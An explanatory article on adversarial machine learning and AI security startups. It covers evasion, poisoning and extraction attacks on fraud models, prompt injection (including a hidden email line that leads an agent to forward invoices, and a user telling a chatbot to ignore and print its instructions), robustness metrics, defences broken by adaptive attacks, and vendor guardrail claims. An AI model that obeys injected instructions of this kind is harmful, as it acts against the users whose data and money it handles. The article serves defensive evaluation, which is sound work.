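# AI security startups: their products, their academic founders and whether buyers can verify robustness claims

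## How machine-learning systems are attacked and how robustness is measured

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems and of defences against them. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from example data instead of following rules written by a programmer, so anyone who can choose what the model sees, in training or in use, has some control over what it does. Early research dealt with spam filters and image recognition. Much of the current work deals with chatbots and with AI agents that read email and make payments on someone's behalf. Since about 2019, researchers in the field have also founded companies that sell protection against such attacks, and larger security firms have bought several of these companies. To judge whether a product works, customers need a definition of withstanding an attack and a way to measure it.

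### Attacks on a fraud model

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes predictive systems, which classify or score things, from generative systems, which produce text or images. Fraud detection is a standard use of predictive systems. Suppose a bank runs a model on every card payment. The model receives a row of numbers (such as the amount, the hour, the type of shop and the age of the account) and returns a score between 0 and 1. The bank holds any payment that scores above 0.8.

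In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input but not the model. Suppose a thief with a stolen card number wants a 900-dollar television, but that purchase would score 0.93. The thief instead buys three 300-dollar gift cards from a supermarket at the hour when the cardholder usually shops. Each payment scores 0.4 and goes through. Real attackers can use crude methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 evasion attempts among them, and the attackers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring images.

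Data poisoning happens earlier, while the model trains. Banks retrain fraud models on recent payments, and a fraudster can supply some of those payments. The fraudster sets up an obscure online shop, opens a few accounts, and for months makes small purchases there that nobody disputes. The bank records them as legitimate, and the next version of the model learns that payments to this shop are safe. Then the fraudster charges stolen cards at the shop. The model's overall accuracy hardly changes, so the bank's routine checks don't detect the problem. The same checks would probably catch a cruder attack meant to ruin the whole model. Poisoning is harder than evasion because it requires influence over training, but Vassilev and colleagues list real cases, including senders who tried to retrain Gmail's spam filter with millions of emails.

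In model theft, or model extraction, an attacker copies the model itself. If the bank rents its scoring model from a supplier that also sells access to others, an attacker can buy access too, submit many thousands of invented payments, record the scores, and train a second model to reproduce them. The copy's internal numbers can differ from the original's as long as it gives similar scores. The stolen copy has some value in itself, and the attacker can also use it to test evasions at leisure, then try only the successful ones on the bank.

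### Prompt injection

Language models are also open to prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in the model's input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. The attack works because the model receives its instructions and the material it should work on as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably marks which is which. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form.

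In direct prompt injection, the attack comes from the user. For example, a customer tells a bank's support chatbot to ignore its earlier instructions and print them in full, and the chatbot prints the confidential instructions the bank wrote for it. A jailbreak is a direct attack that aims to get past the restrictions on what a model may produce.

Indirect prompt injection comes from a third party, and the user is usually the victim. Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email, and a message from a stranger contains a line in white type on a white background telling the assistant to forward recent invoices to an outside address. The assistant processes that line along with everything else, and if it has access to the mailbox, it may well send the invoices. In *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026), which announces a report on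 the subject, the Center for Internet Security explains that current models cannot reliably tell legitimate instructions from malicious ones. The damage grows with what the model can do. An agent, meaning software that calls a language model repeatedly and carries out the actions it selects, may have access to files, payment systems or a company's code.

### What robustness means

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. For the bank, it might describe a thief who wants a score below 0.8, learns only whether each payment went through, and can choose the amount, the shop and the hour but cannot change the age of the account. For an agent, *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) assumes an attacker who can write a calendar entry, an email, a product review or a table cell, but cannot change the user's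 request, the agent or the software that screens incoming text.

How much an attacker knows about the model matters a good deal. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, while a white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. Few real attackers have white-box access, but researchers test against it because they want to measure the worst case and because computer security has long assumed that a system's design will leak.

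With a threat model in hand, the definition is short. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for an input and $y$ for its correct label, and let $S(x)$ be the set of all versions of $x$ that the threat model permits, including $x$ itself. Then

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\,f(x') = y \ \text{ for every } x' \in S(x)\,\big].$$

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change. An input counts as a failure if the model misclassifies even one permitted version of it. Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 fraudulent payments. It catches 900 of them unaltered, so its ordinary accuracy on fraud is 90%. But for 300 of those 900, some permitted disguise would bring the fraud score below the threshold for flagging. That leaves 600 payments that the model catches under every permitted change, so its robust accuracy is 60%.

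For images, researchers usually let $S(x)$ be a small box around the original. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the condition as $\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, which means that no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. Researchers assume that such a small change cannot alter what the picture shows, so the correct label stays the same. Payments and sentences have no equally simple rule. A thief who buys three supermarket gift cards instead of one television commits the same theft, even though the two purchases are numerically far apart.

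### Searching for the worst change

The box came out of work on image classifiers. Attacks on spam filters were already in the literature by 2004, but the modern field largely dates from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who showed that the best image-recognition networks of the day had the same weakness in a startling form. They treated the attack as a search problem. Given an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, find the smallest change $r$ that produces the wrong answer:

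$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m,$$

where the last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values within the valid range. An exact solution is hard to compute, but a standard optimisation routine found good approximations for every network and every image they tried. In one set of examples, a network labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", and a person could barely see that anyone had altered them. Some of the changes also carried over to other networks. On handwritten digits, examples made for one network fooled another between 2% and 87% of the time, depending on the pair, which is why a stolen copy of a model is useful for evasion.

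A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step. The attacker computes, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's error, and then moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the error that training tries to reduce and $\theta$ stands for the model's internal numbers. In the paper's best-known example, the attack makes the model label a picture of a panda "gibbon" by changing each pixel by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store.

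Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such tiny changes suffice because their effects add up across many inputs. Suppose a model multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the total by $\epsilon n$ times the average size of the weights. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and an average weight size of 0.1, a model with ten inputs shifts by 0.01. A model with 150,000 inputs, roughly the number in a small colour photograph, shifts by 150. No single pixel changes noticeably, but all the changes push the total in the same direction. Deep networks are more complicated, but the researchers argued that they behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

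The attack also led to a defence called adversarial training, which adds altered examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. One network misclassified 89.4% of images of handwritten digits altered by the one-step method, but a network of the same kind misclassified 17.9% after adversarial training. Adding random noise of the same size to the training images barely helped, leaving error rates of 86% to 90%.

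### Tests give an upper bound, certificates a lower one

That 17.9% error rate means robust accuracy is at most about 82%, because the figure covers only one attack, whereas robust accuracy depends on every point in the box.

The same holds for any test by attack. Nobody can try every change in $S(x)$, so a tester tries a smaller set of them, $T(x)$. Every input that survives all of $S(x)$ also survives $T(x)$, but an input that survives $T(x)$ may fail under a change outside it. The measured share is therefore at least as high as the true one (leaving aside the sampling error of any finite test set). Adding attacks to the test can only lower the result or leave it unchanged. If a tester tries 50 known disguises on the bank's 1,000 fraudulent payments, and they get only 40 of the 900 that the model catches past it, the tester will report 86% when the true share is 60%, and won't be able to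 tell from that result how large the gap is.

A model can be far more accurate on images with random noise than on images with changes tailored to fool it. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, yet 51% were still classified correctly. Tailored changes with about a sixteenth of that spread reduced accuracy to zero. Testing with random noise alone would have made the model seem fairly robust, even though it had no robustness to tailored changes.

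Practical guides to security testing try to narrow the gap by varying the attacks. For prompt injection, *AI security testing*, a guide from the open AI security project OWASP AI Exchange, recommends collecting known attack texts, tailoring them to the system being tested, and generating variations through synonyms, encodings and format changes. This makes $T(x)$ larger, but according to the guide, resisting such attacks mainly protects against people who are just playing around, since the tools for producing the variations are widely available.

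A lower bound on robustness requires a certificate, which is a proof that the model gives the same answer for every input in $S(x)$. A model that only multiplies and adds has a short proof: changing each input value by at most $\epsilon$ can shift the total by at most $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. If that product is 1.5 and a payment scores 2 points above the threshold, no permitted change can bring it below. Deep networks need more complex methods. In randomised smoothing, the defender classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the result. Formal verification uses the network's own arithmetic to work out how any permitted change could affect its output.

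The share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because an input without a certificate may still be safe. The proof may simply have been too weak to cover it. So

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under tested attacks}.$$

Certificates mostly don't cover the attacks that buyers worry about, so they don't settle most arguments between buyers and sellers. Randomised smoothing, in its usual form, covers changes of small total size to the numbers in an input. It usually certifies only some of the test inputs and reduces accuracy somewhat. Formal verification is hard to apply to large networks. Neither method covers a thief who switches from televisions to gift cards, and there is no obvious way to define a small range of changes to a text that includes every rewording of an instruction.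 Vassilev and colleagues observe that the widely used algorithms of modern AI lack the kind of security proofs that cryptographers often have, and that most defences are used because they appear to work.

### Defences that failed

How far can one trust "appears to work"? The field has a long record on this, and it is poor.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods meant to detect and reject altered images. The methods came from seven recent papers, and each relied on a property that supposedly distinguished altered images from natural ones. Carlini and Wagner broke all ten by writing, for each method, a new objective for the attacker's search that rewarded fooling both the detector and the classifier. An attack designed against the particular defence under test is called an adaptive attack.

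In 2018, a leading conference, ICLR, was full of new defences, and a rebuttal appeared at another, ICML, three months later, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). The rebuttal, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye et al., 2018), studied nine of the defences ICLR had accepted and circumvented seven. It found that many defences had scrambled the gradient, which standard attacks use to work out how to change each pixel. Some did this by adding randomness, others by adding a step that has no usable gradient. The standard attacks then failed, which made the defences look strong. But the images that fooled the models still existed, and an attacker could find them by approximating the missing gradient.

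By 2020 researchers accepted, at least in principle, that they should test new defences with adaptive attacks, and they were attempting such attacks on their own work. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented thirteen of these defences. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and they concluded that nobody can automate adaptive testing because each defence needs an attack tuned to it. This makes it hard for buyers to rely on a standard test.

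There is a case for judging these defences less harshly. Two of the nine in the 2018 study survived it. Adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification have held up better than the rest, though they reduce accuracy or require more computation. The researchers who broke the others often assumed full knowledge of the model and all the computing power they needed, while the phishing gangs were cropping images. A defence that stops low-effort attackers may be worth paying for, but the published evaluations generally supported only that claim, which is much weaker than a claim of robustness.

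Testing became harder still when attention moved to language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that algorithms needing little computation find attacks on image classifiers far better than any person could, so one researcher with a good script can run a strong test, whereas skilled people routinely beat algorithms at attacking language models. Text consists of discrete words, which an algorithm cannot adjust by tiny amounts, and one well-known automated attack uses 500 steps of 512 queries each to tune a suffix of only 20 tokens (word fragments). Because strong tests are slow and expensive, many researchers test their defences with fixed lists of old attack texts or generic algorithms with small computing budgets. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 recent defences and got past all of them, with success rates above 90% for most. The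 original evaluations of most of these defences had reported rates near zero.

### Measuring a detector

Many of the products now on sale include a guardrail, which is software outside a model that inspects its inputs, outputs or actions and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The guardrail contains a detector, a classifier that gives each text a score, and blocks any text that scores above a threshold. A detector can miss attacks or flag harmless inputs, so two numbers are needed to describe its accuracy. The true-positive rate is the share of attacks that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags.

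Lowering a detector's threshold raises both its true-positive rate and its false-positive rate. A vendor can therefore advertise almost any true-positive rate if nobody asks for the false-positive rate. The table shows two imaginary detectors on the same test set of 1,000 attacks and 10,000 harmless texts.

| Detector and threshold | Attacks flagged | Harmless texts flagged | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
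|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, as shipped | 900 | 2,000 | 90% | 20% |
| B, as shipped | 700 | 50 | 70% | 0.5% |
| A, set to 1% false positives | 50 | 100 | 5% | 1% |
| B, set to 1% false positives | 750 | 100 | 75% | 1% |

At their default settings, detector A catches 90% of attacks and detector B catches 70%, but A does so by flagging much of its input, including harmless input. When both are set to a 1% false-positive rate, B catches fifteen times as many attacks as A.

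The false-positive rate is set as low as 1% because attacks are rare in ordinary traffic and false alarms add up quickly. If a company screens a million texts a day and 100 of them are attacks, A would catch about 90 at its shipped threshold and raise some 200,000 false alarms. At a 1% false-positive rate, B would catch about 75 and raise some 10,000 false alarms, which is still a lot to review. The problem is worse for agents because a single task involves many texts. Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any tool output the agent needs. If a task uses ten harmless outputs and the errors are independent, a 1% false-positive rate blocks about 10% of tasks, and a 20% rate blocks about 89%.

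Even a true-positive rate measured at a 1% false-positive rate can overstate how well a detector will perform. Liu chose each detector's threshold on the same harmless texts used to score it, and points out that this favors the detectors, because a company has to set its threshold before the traffic arrives. A buyer can check the false-positive rate before signing a contract, since it depends only on harmless texts, which the buyer has in abundance. The true-positive rate is harder to trust because it depends on which attacks the tester included. Like tested accuracy, it is an upper bound, and an attacker who studies the detector can lower it.

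## What the products do

Vendors sell four main kinds of protection. Some work before a model goes into use and others while it runs.

| Product | What the customer supplies | What comes back | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-file scanner | A model file, before anyone loads it | Pass or fail, with the rules the file broke | Malicious code or hidden paths in the file |
| Stress test | Sample data and, usually, a predictive model | Pass or fail on each test, with a severity | Evasion, along with ordinary data errors |
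| Automated red teaming | Access to a chatbot or agent | The attacks that worked | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, data leaks |
| Guardrail | Each message, as the system runs | A score or a flag | The same attacks, in live use |

Many companies sell several of these together. HiddenLayer, for instance, checks model files for tampering, attacks the same models to find weaknesses, and watches live systems for prompt injection and model theft, according to SiliconANGLE's *As AI security concerns rise* (2026).

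### Scanning model files

Companies often download models that other people trained, and just loading a model file can do harm. Some formats, such as Python's pickle, can hold program code as well as the model's numbers, and that code runs when the file is loaded.

Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Security Rules* describes a scanner for such files. The customer supplies the file's location and a set of rules, and the scanner identifies the file's format, runs the relevant checks and returns a verdict. In the document's example, a file fails both because its format is not on the customer's approved list and because a text template inside it contains an operator that would execute code. Other rules concern the model's origin. One rejects models from publishers that Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, has not verified, so that users don't mistake "facebook-llama" for Meta's real account,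 "meta-llama".

The scanner also looks for one kind of backdoor, a second path in the network's structure that stays idle until an input contains a trigger. The fraudster who taught the bank's model that one shop is safe changed the model's numbers slightly but not its structure, and the documentation lists no rule that would detect that change. A pass therefore means that the scanner found no forbidden code, structure or origin. It is not evidence that the model will resist a cleverly chosen input.

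The scanner's verdict also does not block a model by itself. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Scanning Models*, customers who call the scanner from their own Python code must write the code that rejects a model that fails the scan.

### Stress tests and the first AI Firewall

Robust Intelligence, which started in 2019, built an early product for predictive models. The company's *We instill integrity in AI-based decision making* described its "AI Firewall" as software that learns a specific model's weaknesses and wraps around the model to stop it making mistakes.

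Robust Intelligence's *Product Overview* describes a stress test for which the customer supplied data and preferably also the model and the correct labels. The software then ran hundreds of small tests and rated each failure by how much it hurt the model's performance and how common it was in the data.

Robust Intelligence's *AI Stress Tests* describes several tests on a card-fraud model. One looked for values it had not seen before and found nine payments from operating systems such as "Mac OS X 10.9". Another calculated a normal range for the payment amount, with an upper limit of about 4,396, and found two payments outside it. A third compared groups of customers and found that the model was right on 96.9% of all payments but on 92.9% of those from mobile devices.

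Only one of the tests in that guide resembles an attack. It alters one field of a payment, with no limit on the size of the change, and measures how much the fraud score changes. For the field describing the customer's device, the score changed by an average of 0.0056 over ten payments. The model passed because this was below the warning level of 0.05.

This test does have a threat model, in which the attacker controls one field. But robust accuracy depends on the worst change to each input, whereas the test measures the average drop in score over a small sample. If one fraudulent payment's score had dropped from 0.93 to 0.44 and the other nine scores had not changed, the average drop would have been 0.049. The model would still have passed, even though that payment would have gone through.

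The firewall's rules came from the stress test. Robust Intelligence's *Tabular AI Firewall Realtime* describes an automatically generated file that lists the fields each rule covers, the rule's estimated effect on performance and the action to take. The firewall checked every incoming payment against these rules, then passed it, flagged it, replaced a bad value or blocked it. In Robust Intelligence's *Protecting Your Model with AI Firewall*, an engineer corrupts a payment record by setting one of its counts to 100,000, and the firewall flags the record. By default, the firewall blocked only data that could cause an error, but customers could set it to block outliers too.

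The demonstrations for other kinds of model are similar. Robust Intelligence used an unusually bright picture for an image model, and its *Deploy AI Firewall Realtime* used an empty string for a text model.

None of these inputs comes from an attacker trying to avoid notice. A thief who buys three supermarket gift cards sends three payments with ordinary values in every field, so a rule about outliers would not catch them. The tests had a similar emphasis. Robust Intelligence's *RIME v11 Release Note*, which introduced the firewall, sorted them into abnormal inputs, shifts in the data, performance on subgroups and data cleanliness. The abnormal-input tests included an "adversarial" measure of how the model reacted to altered inputs, but each test altered them by a fixed procedure. Catching bad data is a different service from stopping an intelligent attacker, though bad data is probably the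 more common problem for companies that run models.

### From fraud models to prompts

Robust Intelligence kept the name "AI Firewall" after the original product changed. *Robust Intelligence AI Firewall*, a guide from the monitoring-software company Datadog, describes a tool that inspects users' prompts for prompt injection and for attempts to extract an application's instructions. In *Protect your AI applications with AI Firewall*, Robust Intelligence still promised rules fitted to each model's weaknesses, but by then it found those weaknesses by running automated attacks on language models.

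Other vendors sell much the same thing. Agent Security Index's directory *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* (2026) listed 17 such products in November 2026, five wholly or partly open source. Newer products also cover what an agent connects to. AIR Security's firewall, described in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With \$50 Million* (Townsend, 2026), checks agents' plugins and other add-ons for malicious instructions and excessive permissions. HiddenLayer is adding a product for autonomous coding agents.

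Academic attacks moved into products more easily than academic defences. Robust Intelligence named two published attack algorithms, Tree of Attacks with Pruning and Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), among the tools behind its later firewall. GCG adjusts a string of text until a model answers a request it would normally refuse. Gray Swan, which grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, released a fast version of GCG as free software in July 2024, according to its *Latest News*.

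These vendors' product descriptions rarely mention adversarial training or certification, two defences that had withstood researchers' attacks better than most. Robust Intelligence's overview of its early product mentions neither, although the product covered image models, for which researchers had developed both.

Startups likely favor filters for commercial as much as technical reasons. Adversarial training changes the model itself, so the seller needs access to the training process, which a company that rents a language model from its developer usually can't provide. Certificates don't cover reworded text. A filter needs neither access to the model's internals nor a proof, and customers can install one quickly. Lakera, a guardrail company that now belongs to the security firm Check Point, tells customers to expect installation to take hours rather than days.

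Vendors train their detectors on attacks, which is adversarial training in a loose sense. This improves the detectors but doesn't make the models behind them any less vulnerable.

### One request through a guardrail

Gray Swan's *How Cygnal Works* describes in detail how Cygnal, a current guardrail, handles a request. The guardrail runs separately from the language model. The customer's agent sends Cygnal the conversation so far and waits for a score.

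In the earlier example, an employee wants a summary of the morning's email, which contains a hidden instruction to forward recent invoices. The scores here are invented.

1. The agent sends the employee's request to Cygnal, together with the name of a policy, which is a list of rules the customer has chosen. Cygnal returns 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means that a violation is more likely. The customer's code compares this with a threshold, 0.5 in Gray Swan's example, and lets the request through.
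2. The agent passes the request to the language model, which asks to open the inbox. The agent can have Cygnal check this action, known as a tool call, before carrying it out.
3. The inbox returns forty emails. The agent sends them to Cygnal, labelled as the output of a tool, and Cygnal searches them for indirect prompt injection. If it recognises the hidden instruction, it reports an injection and returns a high score, say 0.92. The agent stops and shows the employee a standard message that the customer wrote for blocked requests.
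4. Suppose instead that the emails score only 0.3. They go to the language model, which obeys the hidden line and asks to forward the invoices. The agent now sends Cygnal the conversation again, including the requested action. Forwarding invoices to a stranger is an odd way to summarise email, so this check may succeed where the earlier one failed.
5. If this check also returns a score below 0.5, the agent forwards the invoices. Cygnal logs the result of every check, so the company's staff can at least find out later what happened.

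Documents that a chatbot retrieves from a company's files go through the same check as the emails.

In this sequence, Cygnal only returns a score, and the customer's software does any blocking. Customers can also connect Cygnal through a gateway, software that routes a company's AI traffic. TrueFoundry's *Gray Swan Cygnal* describes a setup in which the gateway, not Cygnal, applies the threshold. The checks on inputs and outputs are both optional, and Cygnal can find an injection in an email only if the agent sends that email to Cygnal.

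Even a good detector cannot catch an attack in content it never receives. Apache APISIX's *ai-lakera-guard* documents a plug-in that connects the APISIX gateway to Lakera's guardrail. The plug-in does not send the contents of tool calls to Lakera, and if a model's reply consists only of a tool call, such as a request to forward invoices, the gateway releases it unscanned. By contrast, the guardrail described in OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* focuses on tool calls and compares each one with the user's goal before the agent carries it out.

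Customers must also decide what an agent does when the guardrail returns an error or takes too long. The agent can fail closed, blocking the request, but then a fault in the guardrail can halt the service. It can instead fail open, letting the request through and logging it, which keeps the service running but gives an attacker a reason to overload the guardrail.

### Settings, delays and false alarms

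Gray Swan's customers choose a numerical threshold for blocking. They can also set a rule to "observe", so that Cygnal records violations of that rule without counting them toward the threshold. Lakera's *Policies* defines four levels of strictness for customers to choose from. L1, the most lenient, produces very few false positives. L4, which Lakera labels "paranoid", flags anything that might be an attack and produces more false positives.

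Lakera sets L4 as the default, but in its evaluation guide it recommends that customers test with a policy suited to their own use and start at a lenient level. A tester who keeps the default could therefore publish quite different figures from one who follows the guide.

Results also depend on what the vendor counts as an attack. Lakera's *Prompt Defense* excludes "Give me the secret" on the grounds that the request is harmful only if the model has access to a secret, and developers should not have given it one. Lakera also doesn't count a question about building a bomb as a prompt attack, and leaves it to a separate content filter. A test set that labels such texts as prompt attacks would lower the detector's true-positive rate only because its definition differs from Lakera's. According to Lakera's *API Overview*, the company issues a new version number when it retrains the detector, so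 a test result strictly applies only to the version tested.

Lakera aims to check typical requests in under 150 milliseconds, a delay that a person chatting with a bot would hardly notice. But if an agent makes 20 tool calls and checks the content before and after each one, the 40 checks add six seconds at 150 milliseconds each.

NVIDIA, which offers its own guardrail software, measured the trade-off between delay and detection in *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications*. Its test chatbot, which used a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model, took an average of 0.91 seconds to answer without guardrails and 1.44 seconds with three kinds of guardrail. The share of policy violations it detected rose from 75% to 98.9%. The extra half second seems reasonable for that improvement, though NVIDIA used only 215 conversations of its own, and its published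 results give no separate rate for harmless requests that the guardrails refused.

Cygnal's customers can have the detector reason before it gives a score. This may improve detection, but it adds delay, so Gray Swan recommends leaving it off for live traffic.

The products also raise false alarms. A company that screens a million texts a day would get about 1,000 of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the figure Lakera gives for a successful trial. Each one may make a chatbot refuse a customer's question or an agent stop halfway through a task. If the company sends alerts to its security staff instead of blocking automatically, the staff have to read them, and Lakera (2025) warns that analysts lose faith in tools that give them too many irrelevant findings.

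According to Lakera's evaluation guide, the most common cause of false positives is developers putting their own instructions to the model inside the user's message. The detector flags these instructions because they look like an injection there. Gray Swan gives its customers a similar warning.

### Where vendors get their attacks

A detector learns from examples, so vendors need attacks to train on, preferably ones that their competitors lack. Gray Swan gets many of its attacks from Arena, a public competition in which people attack AI models for prizes. In the company announcement *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, Link (2026) reported more than 15,000 participants and more than a million recorded attacks. Gray Swan uses these attacks to train the models behind Cygnal and Shade, its automated attacker.

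According to Gray Swan's *Find Your AI Vulnerabilities Before an Attack*, Shade tests a customer's own combination of model, instructions, data and tools. It reports the attacks that worked, with suggested fixes and test cases that engineers can rerun.

Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* outlines a basic design shared by automated attackers from different firms. An operator describes a goal in ordinary language. An AI agent then picks attack strategies, disguises the attacks by methods such as encoding the text or translating it into a language with little training data, and runs them against the target. A language model judges which attacks succeeded. With an agent from the security firm Dreadnode, one operator ran 674 attacks on a Meta model in about three hours, far faster than a person could work by hand. The results depend on the judging model's accuracy.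 If it mistakes a polite refusal for compliance, the report will list a weakness that does not exist, and if it mistakes compliance for a refusal, the report will miss a real weakness.

The three parts of Gray Swan's platform are meant to reinforce one another. Gray Swan promises in *Close the AI Attack Surface* that every vulnerability Shade finds "becomes a defense Cygnal enforces". This promise is easy to keep for the exact text of an attack. Whether Cygnal would also stop a reworded version depends on how well its detector generalises, and an adaptive attacker will look for wording it misses.

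Lakera gets its attack prompts from a game called Gandalf. Players try to talk an AI character into revealing information, over eight levels of increasing difficulty, according to CybersecTools' *Check Point Gandalf*. Later levels add defences such as a filter on the character's output. Check Point says in *AI Security Solutions* that it now uses the players' attacks to strengthen its guardrail and its red-teaming service, and it puts the number of players at over a million. When Check Point explained why it had picked Lakera over other firms, it called Gandalf "a unique asset" that had produced millions of attack prompts in many languages, according to CIO&Leader's *The Next Step for CloudGuard*.

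Arena and Gandalf both collect attempts by inventive people to attack language models, which people still do better than algorithms. Gandalf has far more players, but they all have the same goal of making a chatbot give up information. Their prompts probably show a lot about how people phrase direct prompt injection and much less about how someone might hide an instruction in an invoice. Arena has run competitions on agents, including one with the UK's AI Security Institute that offered $170,000 in prizes, so its participants have more reason to persist and a wider range of targets. Neither product's players attack the system that a given customer will run.

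### What the advertisements promise

Vendors make bolder claims in their advertisements than in their technical documentation. In *Runtime Defense That Evolves as Fast as the Threats*, Gray Swan advertises Cygnal as having "the lowest bypass rate in the industry", meaning that a smaller share of attacks gets past it than past any competing product. The page does not specify the attacks, the competitors or the date of the comparison. It also omits the threshold, which matters most because customers set it themselves, and a guardrail that blocked every message would have a bypass rate of zero.

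Gray Swan's *Your AI Systems Will Misbehave* makes a stronger claim: "the highest block rate, lowest false positive rate, and lowest latency on the market". This would be impressive if true, because no vendor could achieve both the highest block rate and the lowest false positive rate just by moving a threshold. But Gray Swan doesn't say there whether all three hold at the same setting. It does say that Cygnal may detect more when it reasons first and is fastest when it doesn't, so the best block rate and the lowest latency may come from different settings.

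The bypass-rate page also has the heading "Every Input. Every Output. Every Tool Call." and describes Cygnal as sitting "inline", between users and the model. A buyer would take this to mean complete coverage with automatic blocking. According to the technical documentation, Cygnal is called separately from the model. The customer decides what to send it and what to do with its response, so complete coverage is possible only if the customer's engineers build it.

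Gray Swan's page for Shade, *AI Vulnerability Assessment*, offers to "identify all potential AI security vulnerabilities before deployment". No product that works by trying attacks can literally do this, because failing to find a vulnerability doesn't show that none exists. The page also doesn't define "vulnerability", so fifty wordings of one trick could count as one vulnerability or as fifty. Without a definition, a buyer can't judge whether a list of vulnerabilities is complete.

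Lakera's claim of false-positive rates "as low as 0.1-0.2%" is better than these because it contains a number. But "as low as" describes the best cases, and Lakera does not give the true-positive rate at the same settings. The denominator is also unclear. Lakera compares its figure with the roughly 20% it attributes to traditional tools for finding flaws in code, and for those tools "false-positive rate" often means the share of warnings that are wrong.

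The difference is large when attacks are rare. At the company that screens a million texts a day, 100 of them attacks, a guardrail that flags 0.1% of harmless texts raises about 1,000 false alarms a day and at most 100 correct ones, so over 90% of its warnings are wrong. People often measure code scanners by the share of warnings that are wrong, and by that measure the guardrail's rate is much worse than 20%. If Lakera means that only 0.1% of its warnings are wrong, the same company would see a false alarm about once every ten days.

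## The companies, their founders and their buyers

A customer who can't learn much from an advertisement may look instead at who founded, invested in and later bought the company. Those facts are easier to establish than a detector's true-positive rate, but they mostly describe the business, and the customer has to do some work to see what they imply about the product.

### Robust Intelligence

Yaron Singer, a computer science professor at Harvard, founded Robust Intelligence in 2019 with Kojin Oshiba, who had taken his graduate seminar as an undergraduate. Warner's *A Robust Safeguard for Generative AI* gives the most detailed account of the company. Sequoia Capital, the company's first investor, published it, which is a reason to discount its praise, but it describes openly how the early sales came about.

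Singer's idea dated from his doctoral work at UC Berkeley, where he started a company that used machine learning to decide how much to pay people for posting advertisements on social media. The system kept producing wrong answers, and Singer came to blame the way algorithms rely on predictions. He gives the example of a map application in which a model predicts how long each street will take to drive and an ordinary algorithm picks the fastest route. The algorithm treats the predictions as exact, so small errors in them can lead to a bad route. This can happen without an attack, which may help explain why the security company's first tests had more to do with bad data than with adversaries.

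In late 2019 Singer ran a pilot for JPMorgan Chase that revealed weaknesses in the bank's models. The bank turned him down after one of its engineers concluded that it had no current need for such a product. Robust Intelligence made its first sale in September 2020, to the travel company Expedia, after a cold message on LinkedIn. At the time it had only a realistic mock-up of its product, made in a design program. Expedia's vice president of data science wanted the product for quality assurance, perhaps more than for security, because he had many good researchers who were weaker at programming. Three months before the delivery date, seven of the startup's twelve employees left, discouraged at having won one customer in a year and a half. The other five delivered on time. JPMorgan Chase later returned and became a customer, as did Deloitte, Intuit and the US government.

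Expedia's decision shows that a credible founder could sell a product in this market on a description alone, at least when no competitor had anything similar. It is not evidence of robustness, because Expedia made it before there was a product to attack.

In January 2023 the company was about to sign a seven-figure contract with a large consulting firm. The firm's chief executive then returned from the World Economic Forum in Davos, where language models had been the main topic, and doubted that a product for predictive models was still relevant. Other customers paused their spending. Oshiba led two engineers who aimed to build a prototype firewall for language models in six weeks, and within six months the whole company was working on it. When Cisco made its bid in the summer of 2024, the firewall was at most about eighteen months old. Singer was known for older research, mostly on other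 problems.

Robust Intelligence raised $44 million in funding rounds between 2019 and 2021, and Cisco had invested in the company before buying it, according to SecurityWeek's *Cisco to Acquire AI Security Firm Robust Intelligence*. Cisco completed the purchase on 24 September 2024, according to its *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI* (2024), which gives no price. Warner reports a bid of $400 million, a figure that comes from the seller's side, and writes that Singer already had three other offers.

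### Gray Swan

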